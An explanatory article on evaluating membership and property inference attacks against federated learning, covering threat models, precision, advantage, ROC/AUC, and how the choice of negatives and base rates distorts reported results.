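# Metrics for property inference and membership inference attacks on collaborative learning

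## The two attacks and the four possible outcomes of a guess

In collaborative learning, several parties train one machine-learning model while keeping their data to themselves. Each party computes an update (gradients or changed model parameters) from its own records and shares it, usually through a central server. The best-known form is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect in a data centre. Hospitals and banks can use the same scheme. The European Union (2025) briefing *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* distinguishes "cross-device" training, in which a great many phones or watches each hold one user's data, from "cross-silo" training, in which a few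 organisations each hold a lot of data.

Keeping records local does not guarantee that their contents stay private. McMahan and colleagues described an example in a footnote, in which a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text and a phone sends the gradient over all its local text. The non-zero entries of that gradient correspond exactly to the words the user has typed. They considered a dense model, such as an image network, a harder target, but thought attacks on it were still possible.

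Two kinds of attack exploit this leak. In membership inference, the attacker tries to decide whether a particular record was in the training data. In property inference, the attacker tries to decide whether a batch, a participant's data or a whole dataset has some property. Scoring either attack means comparing the attacker's guesses with the truth, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see.

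### What a training round exposes

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the often millions of numbers that determine its output for any input. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on a given record. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter that would raise the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, computes the gradient on a small batch of records, moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats with another batch.

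There are two main arrangements for doing this jointly, and Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, attacked both. In the first, the participants share gradients after every batch. Round $t$ goes like this:

1. Each participant $k$ downloads the current parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ from the server.
2. It picks one batch $b$ of its own data (32 photos, in most of the image experiments by Melis and colleagues) and computes the gradient $g_t^k = \nabla L(b;\theta_{t-1})$.
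3. It sends that gradient to the server.
4. The server waits for everyone, adds the gradients up and takes one step, $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\sum_k g_t^k$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

In the second arrangement, model averaging, each participant downloads the model and trains it alone, perhaps for several passes over its whole dataset. It sends back the resulting model $\theta_t^k$, and the server averages the models, weighting each by its participant's number of records: $\theta_t = \sum_k \frac{n^k}{n}\theta_t^k$, where $n^k$ is the number of records participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. McMahan and colleagues wanted this mainly to save communication, because uploading from a phone is slow compared with computing on it. A phone with 600 records that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps but sends only the final model. If every participant takes just one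 local step on all its data, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients, so the two arrangements are ends of a scale that runs from one local step to many.

The server receives each participant's contribution separately, unless something prevents it. A participant sees only the joint model before and after each round, but can subtract its own contribution from the change to get the combined contribution of the others.

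| | What the server sees | What a participant can work out, two parties | What a participant can work out, three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients after every batch | Each participant's gradient for one batch | The other party's gradient for one batch | The sum of the others' gradients, one batch each |
| Model averaging | Each participant's locally trained model | The other party's net change over all its local steps | A weighted mix of the others' net changes |

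In the participant's columns, each number the attacker sees is computed from more records the further down and to the right it is. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) measured how much the server's better position helps in membership inference against an image classifier under model averaging, where random guessing would be right half the time. An attacker who only watches was right 79.2% of the time from the server's position and 72.2% from a participant's. An attacker who also tampers with the updates did better from both positions, and a server that cut one participant off from the rest reached 87.3%.

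*Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a blog post from the UK government body CDEI, working with the US standards institute NIST, describes defences that remove the server's advantage by hiding individual updates from the organisation that aggregates them. With secure aggregation, for example, the server recovers only the sum of the updates, but anyone who obtains the finished model can still attack it.

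The attacker is usually assumed to follow the protocol and only observe. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) assumes such an "honest-but-curious" server and calls this the predominant threat model for federated language models. A participant can also attack this way and is hard to catch, because a passive attacker's messages conform to the protocol and a server that checks only the size or direction of updates finds nothing odd (*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, 2026). Outsiders who intercept the traffic could also attack. An accuracy of, say, 75% is therefore not directly comparable between an attack that needs every participant's update and one that needs only the joint model.

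### An exact record, or a property of the data

In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. For example, several hospitals might train a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, and the attacker, who already has one person's record, tries to find out whether it was included. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) uses a very similar example to explain why merely confirming membership can breach privacy, since it reveals the person's diagnosis.

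Only collaborative learning raises the narrower question of which client's data a record was in. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, distinguish this from finding that the record was somewhere in the joint training data. If the clients are hospitals, identifying the client also shows where the patient went for treatment, and so perhaps roughly where the patient lives. A participant who sees only the aggregate will struggle to identify the client without outside information.

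Melis and colleagues give an example of property inference in which Bob's photos help to train a model that classifies faces by gender. The attacker infers that Alice appears in some of the photos. Classifying gender doesn't require the model to reveal this, since Alice's presence doesn't distinguish one gender from the other. The attacker may try to infer whether Alice appears in a single batch or anywhere in Bob's dataset, or when she starts to appear.

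Other authors use the term more broadly. NIST uses property inference (or distribution inference) to mean learning global facts about the training data, such as the fraction of people with a sensitive attribute. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard formal version, in which the attacker must tell whether the group of interest makes up a share $t_0$ of the training data or a larger share $t_1$. When $t_0 = 0$, the attacker must tell whether the group is present at all, which is close to the question about Alice.

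Answering one of the two questions does not necessarily answer the other. An attacker may be sure that Alice is in Bob's photos without being able to say whether any particular picture was used in training. An attacker who correctly establishes that one picture of Alice was not in the data may still be wrong to conclude that she is absent. The attacks also need different data. Membership inference starts from the exact record, while the property attack of Melis and colleagues starts from examples with and without the property, such as other photos of Alice and photos of other people. The attacker uses these examples to learn what each kind of update looks like.

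Property inference concerns a dataset rather than a person, and *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that it is generally not much of a privacy problem. The paper makes an exception for federated learning when a client's data cover just one or a few people. This exception is the normal case on phones, because each phone holds its own user's data, so a fact about the dataset is very nearly a fact about the user. The argument is stronger for a hospital with 50,000 patients.

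### Counting right and wrong guesses

For either attack, suppose the attacker must answer yes or no. A "positive" is a case where the true answer is yes. In membership inference, that is a record that was in the training data, and in property inference, it is a batch that contains Alice. Each guess has one of four outcomes. Here is an invented membership attack, tried on 100 records that were in the training data and 100 that were not.

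| | Attack answers "member" | Attack answers "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a member | 60 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Really a non-member | 15 false positives (FP) | 85 true negatives (TN) | 100 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | 200 |

All the basic measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR, recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 60/100 = 0.60 |
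| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 15/100 = 0.15 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60/75 = 0.80 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 145/200 = 0.725 |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | (0.60 + 0.85)/2 = 0.725 |
| Advantage | TPR − FPR | 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 |

The first two use the rows of the outcome table, which group records by whether they really are members. The attack found 60% of the members and wrongly labelled 15% of the non-members as members. Precision uses the column of records that the attack called members. There were 75 of these, and 80% really were members. Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the true positives in the numerator, but recall divides by the number of actual members and precision by the number of records the attack called members.

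Accuracy and balanced accuracy agree here only because the two groups are the same size. With 900 non-members instead of 100, and the same two rates, the attack would correctly classify 60 members and 765 non-members. Accuracy would be 0.825, while balanced accuracy would still be 0.725.

Advantage takes a little more explaining. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined it through a game. Someone trains a model on a random sample from a population and then flips a fair coin. Depending on the coin, the attacker receives either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the population, and must say which it is. Membership advantage is twice the probability of a correct answer, minus one. Half the time the record comes from the training set and the attacker is right with probability TPR; the other half it is a fresh one and the attacker is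 right with probability 1 − FPR. Hence

$$2\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{FPR})\right] - 1 = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

An attacker who ignores the model and answers "member" at random, however often, has equal true positive and false positive rates, and so an advantage of zero. A perfect attack has an advantage of one. Advantage is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. For example, a balanced accuracy of 0.725 corresponds to an advantage of 2 × 0.725 − 1 = 0.45.

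### Scores, thresholds and base rates

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes the common blueprint for membership inference, in which the attack computes a score for a given model and record, typically from the loss. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on, so a low loss suggests a member. The attacker then needs a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no answer. In the simple version that NIST describes, the attacker answers "member" whenever the loss is below the average loss on the training examples.

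Suppose the invented attack gives every record a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the record is more likely to be a member, and that the table above used a threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold changes all four counts, even though the attack stays the same.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
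| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.28 |

With a lower threshold, the attack correctly identifies more members but also mislabels more non-members as members. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under the curve.

The base rate is the share of real positives among the cases the attacker considers. In the invented test it is one half, because half of the records are members by design. Nasr and colleagues also used equal groups, with 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members for the image classifier. An attacker outside the laboratory cannot choose the base rate. If someone searches a list of a city's residents for the patients in a rare-disease dataset, only one name in several thousand may be a member. TPR and FPR do not depend on the base rate, since each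 is calculated within one group, but precision uses both groups and so changes with the base rate.

An evaluator has to make these choices in order, because each one limits the next. The first step is to check what the attack outputs. Melis and colleagues, for example, scored their property inference by AUC but reported only precision for their membership inference, whose rule gave a yes or no. The evaluator then builds the test by deciding exactly what the attacker is guessing and which negatives to include alongside the positives. Only then can the evaluator choose the measures and, if the attack produces scores, set a threshold without using answers that a real attacker would not have. The last step is to check how accuracy varies across records, since an attack that is right 72.5% of the time over 200 records may identify a few of them with near certainty and do no better than chance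 on the rest.

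## The attack's output: a score or a yes/no answer

*Inference Attacks Against Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) does not report an AUC for membership inference because its rule "is binary and does not produce a probability score". A yes/no rule has no threshold to vary, so it does not produce an ROC curve. The version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019 has the same membership figures and explanation.

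### From a gradient to a list of words

The membership attack works on models whose input is a set of discrete items, such as the words in a review or the places a person has visited. Melis and colleagues call both "words". These models begin with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. For Yelp reviews of doctors, the table had 5,000 rows of 100 numbers. The model looks up only the rows for the words in a review. Changing any other row would not affect the loss, so the gradient for that row is exactly zero. If a row's gradient is not zero, its word was in the batch.

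With two parties, the attack goes like this:

1. In round $t$, the attacker subtracts its own update from the change in the joint model. The target's update remains.
2. The attacker lists the words whose rows are non-zero. Call this set $V_t$.
3. After $T$ rounds, the attacker has the sets $V_1, \ldots, V_T$.
4. To test a record $r$ that contains the words $V_r$, the attacker checks whether $V_r \subseteq V_t$ for at least one $t$. If so, the answer is "member", and otherwise "non-member".

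This takes little computation, since the attacker doesn't have to train anything. But Bai and colleagues point out that it needs an embedding layer, so it does not work on images or tables of numbers.

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) uses the same step to begin reconstructing whole sentences, and notes that the attacker learns which words occur but not how often. The attacker also doesn't learn their order or which record each word came from. The paper's example is a batch that yields "Let", "The", "cat", "chases", "dogs", "lie", "mouse", "sleeping", "the" and a full stop. The sentences "The cat chases the mouse." and "Let sleeping dogs lie." would produce exactly this list, but "The mouse chases the cat." also passes the subset test, even if nobody trained on it.

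### Perfect recall, and more false positives in larger batches

If the target trained on a record, all of the record's words are in the list for the batch that contained it. The attacker therefore always answers "member" for such a record, and recall is 1 by construction. An attacker who answered "member" every time would also have a recall of 1, so only the number of false positives distinguishes the two.

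Melis and colleagues measured precision on two datasets. They split each dataset evenly between the target and the attacker and trained for 3,000 rounds. Yelp-health has 17,938 reviews of medical specialists. FourSquare has the check-ins of 15,548 people in New York, and each record is one person's set of places. The last column for each dataset below gives the number of false positives per member, which is $1/\text{precision} - 1$ with perfect recall.

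| Yelp-health batch size | Precision | False positives per 100 members | FourSquare batch size | Precision | False positives per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.92 | 9 | 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 19 | 200 | 0.98 | 2 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 33 | 500 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 256 | 0.66 | 52 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 32 |
| 512 | 0.62 | 61 | 2,000 | 0.62 | 61 |

A larger batch contains more distinct words, so all the words of a record outside the batch are more likely to appear in it. With batches of about 500, precision was 0.91 on FourSquare but only 0.62 on Yelp-health, probably because places identify a person better than common words identify a review. The FourSquare vocabulary had 30,000 places, and everyone in the dataset had been to at least 10. A batch of 100 people averages about 3,400 check-ins, which can cover at most about 11% of those places. A batch of 2,000 averages about 68,000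 check-ins, more than two for every place.

Shrinking the vocabulary has a similar effect, because it leaves fewer words in each record to check. Melis and colleagues tried this as a defence. On FourSquare, the attack's precision fell from 0.91 with a vocabulary of 30,000 places to 0.65 with 3,000 and 0.52 with 1,000. However, the AUC of the gender classifier the parties were training also fell, from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. On a corpus of student writing, cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered precision only from 0.94 to 0.82.

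The number of records behind an update matters more than the batch size. If eleven participants each use batches of 32, an attacker who is one of them sees the combined words of 320 records from the other ten. Under model averaging, even a single participant's update covers its whole dataset. A clinic's thousands of reviews would probably contain most of a 5,000-word vocabulary, and the subset test would then flag almost any record as a member.

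Later attacks on text have had the same problem. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack called DAGER, which checks whether a candidate word fragment's embedding could have contributed to the first layer's gradient. The check can't tell right candidates from wrong ones once the batch has as many fragments as the gradient has dimensions. The paper shows that an attacker can recover more sentences by subtracting the contribution of those already recovered. So a large batch gives less protection against a more elaborate attack than the 2019 figures might suggest.

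Perfect recall also requires the target to use every record at least once and the attacker to see every update in full. The first condition was easy to meet here. The target had about 8,970 Yelp reviews and trained on 3,000 batches of 32, so it used each review about 10.7 times on average. The second condition would fail if participants shared only part of their gradients, since a single missing word would make a real member fail the test in that round.

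### False matches over many rounds

The attacker answers "member" after a single match, so a non-member has a fresh chance of being flagged in every round. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular non-member matches one batch by accident. If the rounds are independent, it escapes all $T$ of them with probability $(1-p)^T$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1-(1-p)^T.$$

For example, suppose a review has three rare words, each found in one review in 1,000, and its other words are common enough to appear in every batch. A batch of $B$ reviews contains a given rare word with probability $1-0.999^B$. If the three words occur independently, then $p = (1-0.999^B)^3$.

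| Batch size | Chance of a false match in one batch | Chance of at least one in 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 32,000 | 9% |
| 64 | 1 in 4,200 | 51% |
| 128 | 1 in 580 | 99% |
| 256 | 1 in 87 | Nearly 100% |

Doubling a small batch roughly doubles the chance of finding each rare word, and so multiplies the chance of finding all three by nearly eight. More rounds also raise the chance that the review is flagged. With batches of 64, that chance is 2% within 100 rounds, 21% within 1,000 and 51% within 3,000. To keep it at 1% over 3,000 rounds, $p$ would have to be about 1 in 300,000.

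Real rounds are not independent, because the target draws every batch from the same few thousand reviews. If one of the three rare words appears in none of them, the tested review will never match. If one training review contains all three, the tested review will probably match whenever a batch includes that training review.

Putting an average $p$ into the formula is also a mistake. Suppose half of the non-members can never match and the other half have $p = 0.002$. With the average of 0.001, the formula gives 95% of non-members flagged after 3,000 rounds. The true figure is about 50%, because nearly all of the second half match at some point. Differences like this between records may be why precision in the 2019 experiments declined gradually instead of collapsing.

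### In the training data, or in this batch?

Melis and colleagues describe the membership test in two slightly different ways. In their definition of the rule, the attacker concludes from a match in any round that the record was in the target's dataset. In their report of the experiment, the attacker compares a record with one batch and concludes from a match that the record is in that batch.

A guess that a record was used can be correct for the training data as a whole but wrong for a particular batch. Suppose the target used a review in round 7, and in round 12 the attacker finds the same words, which came from other reviews. The attacker would be correct to say that the review is in the training data, but saying that it is in the round 12 batch would be a false positive.

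The meaning of a precision of 0.92 also depends on whether the attack tests for membership in a batch or in the whole dataset. With batches of 32, a review from the target's data is in about one batch in 280. If the evaluator tested that review against every batch, there would be about 279 batches without it for each batch with it, so a precision of 0.92 would require a very low false positive rate. With batches of 512, the review would be in about one batch in 18. The base rate would therefore differ between rows of the precision table, making them not directly comparable. When the attack tests for membership in the whole dataset, the base rate depends only on how many members and non-members the evaluator chose to test.

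The dataset reading seems more likely. Melis and colleagues explain the perfect recall by saying that a true member's words must be in at least one of the observed batches, which is the argument for the any-round rule. They also describe the best FourSquare result as inferring whether a location profile "was used to train" the classifier. Still, anyone reproducing the figures should say which reading they chose.

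### How the property attack gets a score

The property attack starts from the attacker's own examples, for instance photos of people with and without sunglasses. During training:

1. The attacker takes the current joint model and computes two gradients from its own examples, one from a batch with the property and one from a batch without it.
2. It labels the two gradients and keeps them. Each round adds another pair.
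3. Once it has enough, it trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
4. It gives the classifier the update it observed from the target. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that the batch is more likely to have the property.

A gradient has one number per model parameter, so Melis and colleagues first shortened it by keeping only the largest value in each block. Their best classifier for images was a random forest of 50 decision trees. If each tree outputs yes or no, the share of trees that output yes is a score with 51 possible values.

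They tested this on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photos, with pairs of a training task and an unrelated property. Half of the target's batches consisted entirely of photos with the property. Some of the results were:

| What the joint model learned | Property the attacker inferred | Correlation between the two | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Race: Black | −0.005 | 1.0 |
| Gender | Sunglasses | −0.025 | 1.0 |
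| Gender | Eyeglasses | 0.157 | 0.94 |
| Smile | Race: Asian | 0.047 | 0.93 |
| Eyewear | Race: Asian | −0.119 | 0.91 |

An AUC of 0.91, the lowest of the 16 results, means that a random batch with the property received a higher score than a random batch without it 91% of the time. Melis and colleagues report the correlations to show that the attacker was not simply detecting the label the model was trained to predict. The AUC would be the same if only a tenth of the batches had the property, as long as the batches of each kind stayed the same. But the two kinds of batch differed as much as possible, since either every example in a batch had the property or none did. Melis and colleagues tested mixed batches separately.

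To decide whether the target's whole dataset has the property, the attacker averages the scores over all rounds. More rounds help here, whereas in the membership attack they produce more false matches. Suppose that batches with the property score 0.2 higher on average, and that scores of either kind have a standard deviation of 0.2, so one batch is weak evidence. If the errors are independent, the average over 100 batches has a standard deviation of only 0.02. When every batch has the property, the average rises by 0.2, or ten standard deviations. Averaging works less well for a rare property. If only one batch in ten has it, the average rises by just 0.02, or about one standard deviation.

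The membership attack gave a yes/no answer because of the rule it used, but the same leak can also be used to produce a score. On Yelp-health, Melis and colleagues also inferred which kind of doctor the reviews in a batch were about, using the same lists of words in the embedding gradient. They used logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For obstetricians, the words with the largest weights included "pregnancy", "delivery" and "ultrasound". With this score they could report an AUC, which was almost perfect.

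### One point or a whole curve

A yes/no rule has one true positive rate and one false positive rate, so it is a single point on the ROC plot. The membership rule has a true positive rate of 1, so its point lies on the top edge, at a position set by its false positive rate. With a score, the attacker can choose among many points.

Software can compute an AUC from yes/no answers by drawing straight lines from the bottom left corner of the ROC plot to the attack's single point and on to the top right corner, then measuring the area underneath. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that this area equals the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. For the invented attack with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.15, the "AUC" is 0.725. For any rule with perfect recall, it is $1 - \mathrm{FPR}/2$.

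The calculation depends on how the software treats ties, which are very common when there are only two possible outputs. Most programs count a tie between a positive and a negative as half a success. If ties count as zero, the result is the true positive rate times the true negative rate, which is 0.51 for the invented attack. Muschelli found that two commands in the statistics package Stata gave 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data.

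He also objects that the straight lines suggest trade-offs the predictor cannot offer. An attacker can in fact reach points on the lines by randomizing some of its answers. For example, ignoring half of its "member" answers at random halves its true and false positive rates. But this doesn't help much, because precision stays the same. A membership attack with a precision of 0.62 would find half as many members and still be wrong about 38% of the people it named. An attacker with a useful score would drop the least convincing cases first, which would raise precision.

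Melis and colleagues were therefore right not to report an AUC for the membership rule. Reporting only precision is harder to defend, because precision changes with the base rate. The four confusion-matrix counts, or the false positive rate alongside the recall of 1, would have fully described the rule's single operating point.

### Turning the subset test into a score

The membership rule ignores how many times a record matched. One match in 3,000 rounds and fourteen matches both produce a "yes". A simple score would be the number of matching batches,

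$$c_r = \#\{t : V_r \subseteq V_t\}.$$

The original rule is then the special case in which the attacker answers "member" when $c_r \ge 1$.

Members have an advantage in this count, because each real use guarantees a match. In the Yelp-health experiment with batches of 32, that is about 10.7 matches on average, on top of any accidental ones. Here is what to expect for three invented reviews over 3,000 independent rounds:

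| Review | Chance of an accidental match in one batch | Non-member flagged by the original rule | Expected matches if a non-member | Expected matches if a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rare words | 1 in 32,000 | 9% | 0.09 | 10.8 |
| A few unusual words | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3 | 13.7 |
| Only common words | 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% | 300 | 310 |

If the target works through its data in complete passes, it uses every record at least ten times. The attacker can then require ten matches without missing any members. For the second review, this lowers the chance of wrongly flagging a non-member from 95% to about 0.1%. An attacker who knew where each pass began and ended could lower it further by requiring a match in every pass.

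The raw count isn't enough. The third review gets about 300 matches whether or not it was a member, so it would always rank above the second review, even when only the second was a member. The attacker should compare each count with the number expected by chance for that record. It can estimate this number by drawing many batches of the same size from its own data and seeing how often they contain all of the record's words.

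There is a standard way to make the comparison. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed count if the record is a member, divided by its probability if the record is not. By a result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) applies to membership inference, a threshold on this ratio gives the highest possible true positive rate for a given false positive rate. Suppose that chance alone would give $\lambda$ matches on average and membership would add $m$ more. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, then

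$$\text{likelihood ratio} = e^{-m}\left(1+\frac{m}{\lambda}\right)^{c_r}.$$

For the second review, $\lambda = 3$ and $m = 10.7$. Fourteen matches give a ratio of about 39,000, very strong evidence of membership, while three matches give about 1/470. For the third review, 310 matches give a ratio of only about 1.2, so the attacker has learned almost nothing. The original rule would have output "member" in all three cases. With the ratio as the score, an evaluator could draw an ROC curve and compute an AUC, as for property inference.

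*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that the standard formulation of membership inference now gives each record a score. In federated learning, *United We Defend* (2026) tests defences with an attack called FedMIA, which measures a record in each round, for example by its loss. FedMIA compares these measurements with estimates for non-members, which it derives from the updates of clients other than the target. It then judges membership from all the rounds together.

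Any such comparison is only as accurate as the estimate of chance. Melis and colleagues split each dataset evenly, so the attacker's half would have been a good guide to the target's, but real participants' data often differ. Suppose the target is a heart clinic and the attacker's reviews cover all kinds of doctors. Words such as "cardiologist", "monitor" and "ER" will appear together in the clinic's batches far more often than the attacker expects. A review of another cardiologist would then match too often and get a high membership score, although the attacker had detected a property of the clinic's data.

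## Building the test: what is being guessed, and against which negatives

In the heart clinic example, whether the attacker was wrong depends on whether the question was about the review or the clinic. The evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as a positive before computing any metric. The evaluator then needs negatives that would expose an attack that detects something else, and enough positives and negatives to estimate the rates reliably.

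### A record, a person or a participant

Suppose hospital A has five scans of Alice and trained on four of them, while hospital B has never treated her. The attacker has the fifth scan. The correct answer depends on the question:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Did any participant train on this scan? | No |
| Did any participant train on a scan of Alice? | Yes |
| Did hospital A train on a scan of Alice? | Yes |
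| Did hospital B train on a scan of Alice? | No |
| Does hospital A's latest batch contain a scan of Alice? | Depends on the round |

A "yes" answer therefore counts as a false positive if the unit is the record and a true positive if the unit is the person.

Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022) argue in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* that real attackers mostly care about the person, or "subject". An attacker looking for someone is more likely to have some photos of them than the exact photos used in training. A person's records may also be spread across several participants, such as hospitals.

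Let $S_0$ be a set of subjects that does not include the target $s$, and let $S_1 = S_0 \cup \{s\}$. The attacker must tell whether the training data came from the people in $S_0$ or the people in $S_1$. It doesn't matter which participants hold the target's records, or how many do. This is a kind of property inference where the property is that the joint data include a certain person. The question about Alice in Bob's photos is the same, except that it covers only Bob's data instead of everyone's.

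Suri and colleagues tested this on FEMNIST, a collection of digits and letters handwritten by 3,500 people. Half of the writers were members. Each member had about 140 images spread over 16 participants, who trained on half of those images. The attacker got up to 100 images from each writer that the model had not trained on, counted how many had a loss below a threshold, and answered "member" if enough did. It was right about 82% of the writers, where guessing would give about 50%. In a record-level test, every image the attacker used would have been a negative.

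The unit also matters when testing a defence. Differential privacy limits how much one unit's data can affect the trained model, usually by adding noise, and a parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength (smaller is stricter). Suri and colleagues applied it to three different units, with $\varepsilon = 4$ each time:

| Unit protected | Attack's accuracy on people | Model's accuracy at reading characters |
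|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91.9% |
| One record | 73% | 85.1% |
| One person | 65% | 81.5% |
| One participant | 51% | 41.0% |

Hiding the effect of any single image still leaves the combined effect of about 70 images by the same writer. An evaluator who tested only for individual records could easily miss that combined effect.

The 82% depends on people being distinctive. Another dataset consisted of lines from Shakespeare's plays, with each character as a subject. Against a model trained on it to predict the next letter, the attack was right 50% of the time. Even with the exact training records, it reached only 51%. Suri and colleagues found that the losses for members and non-members were almost identical, presumably because the characters all use letters similarly.

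### In someone's data, or in this participant's

Record-level tests also differ in whose data counts as member data. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) defines the members as the union of all clients' data. Its attacker queries the finished model and does not know which client held a record, so "member" is the correct answer for a record from any client. In *CMI*, Zheng and Li instead have a malicious server single out one of 100 clients, send it tampered models, and examine what it returns. In this test, a record that only another client trained on is a negative.

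The negatives should include some records that other clients trained on, but those in Zheng and Li's test don't. They took 100 records from the target's training data and 100 from a test set that no client trained on, and they report over 90% accuracy when all clients have similar data. An attack that only detected whether *any* client had trained on a record could have scored just as well. The accuracy figure can't rule this out, though it probably isn't what happened, because in the attacked rounds the server keeps the target's model separate from everyone else's.

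If the attacker sees only the joint model, leaving other clients' records out of the negatives would be a serious omission. Suppose an attack perfectly detects whether a record is in the joint data. It makes no mistakes when tested on the target's records and on records from outside the joint data. But if there are 100 clients of equal size with no records in common, and the attacker tries every record in the joint data, the attack attributes all of them to the target and is right for 1% of them.

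A test of "this participant's data" therefore needs two groups of negatives:

- Records from the target's own source that it did not train on. If the attack flags these, it is responding to the kind of data the target has.
- Records that other participants trained on. If the attack flags these, it can't tell whose data a record was in.

It is best to report a false positive rate for each group, since one pooled rate could hide a failure on either.

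### Negatives from another source or period

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, show how much the choice of negatives can change the result. They fine-tuned a small language model on half of the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, then ran a simple loss-based attack against two sets of non-members. The AUC was above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, and about 0.6 when they were the unused half of the Biden titles. The model, the members and the attack were the same both times, so most of the apparent success came from telling the two administrations' titles apart.

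A membership inference test should measure how a record's score changes when the model trains on it. If members and non-members also differ in other ways, comparing their scores mixes those differences into the effect. Even and colleagues describe this as confounding, the problem a medical study has when the treated patients were healthier to begin with.

This is a particular danger in collaborative learning, because participants' data often differ and the obvious source of non-members is somewhere other than the target. In the second experiment by Zheng and Li, for example, each client had records from only half of the classes, but the non-members came from a test set covering all of them. A rule that ignores the model and labels a record a member whenever the target has its class would flag all 100 members and, if the classes are equally common, about 50 of the 100 non-members. It would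 be right about 75% of the time.

Zheng and Li found that differentially private training gave unsatisfactory protection in this setting. They explain that a model trained on half of the classes is biased towards those classes, so non-members from the other half are easy to distinguish. The attack therefore reveals the client's mix of classes, which is a property of its dataset, but this doesn't show that the attacker can tell which records of a given class the client used. Their proposed defence gives some of the client's records labels from the missing classes. The attack then falls to nearly chance, which may be mainly because the defence hides the mix.

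*Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning* (Chang, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by taking members and non-members from the same participant's data. Each participant trains on 30% of its own data and sets aside another 30% as non-members. When Chang and colleagues made the participants' class mixes more different, the average risk fell, although it varied more between participants. If the negatives had come from a common pool, the attack might well have appeared to get stronger.

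### A baseline that never sees the model

There is a simple check for mismatched negatives:

1. Take the members and non-members that the attack will face.
2. Train a basic classifier on some of them to separate the two groups using only their contents, such as words, dates, class labels or pixel statistics. Give it nothing from the model or its updates.
3. Score it on the rest, using the same measure as for the attack.
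4. If it does better than chance, the groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with training.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this for eight published test sets, and their baselines beat the best reported attack on all eight. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, repeated the exercise on newer sets of text and images. Some of the results were:

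| Test set | Measure | Best reported attack | Baseline without the model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | Das and colleagues |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Das and colleagues |
| Research papers one month apart | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | Das and colleagues |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (photos) | AUC | 0.942 | 0.991 | Emelyanov and colleagues |
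| WikiMIA-hard | AUC | 0.640 | 0.577 | Emelyanov and colleagues |

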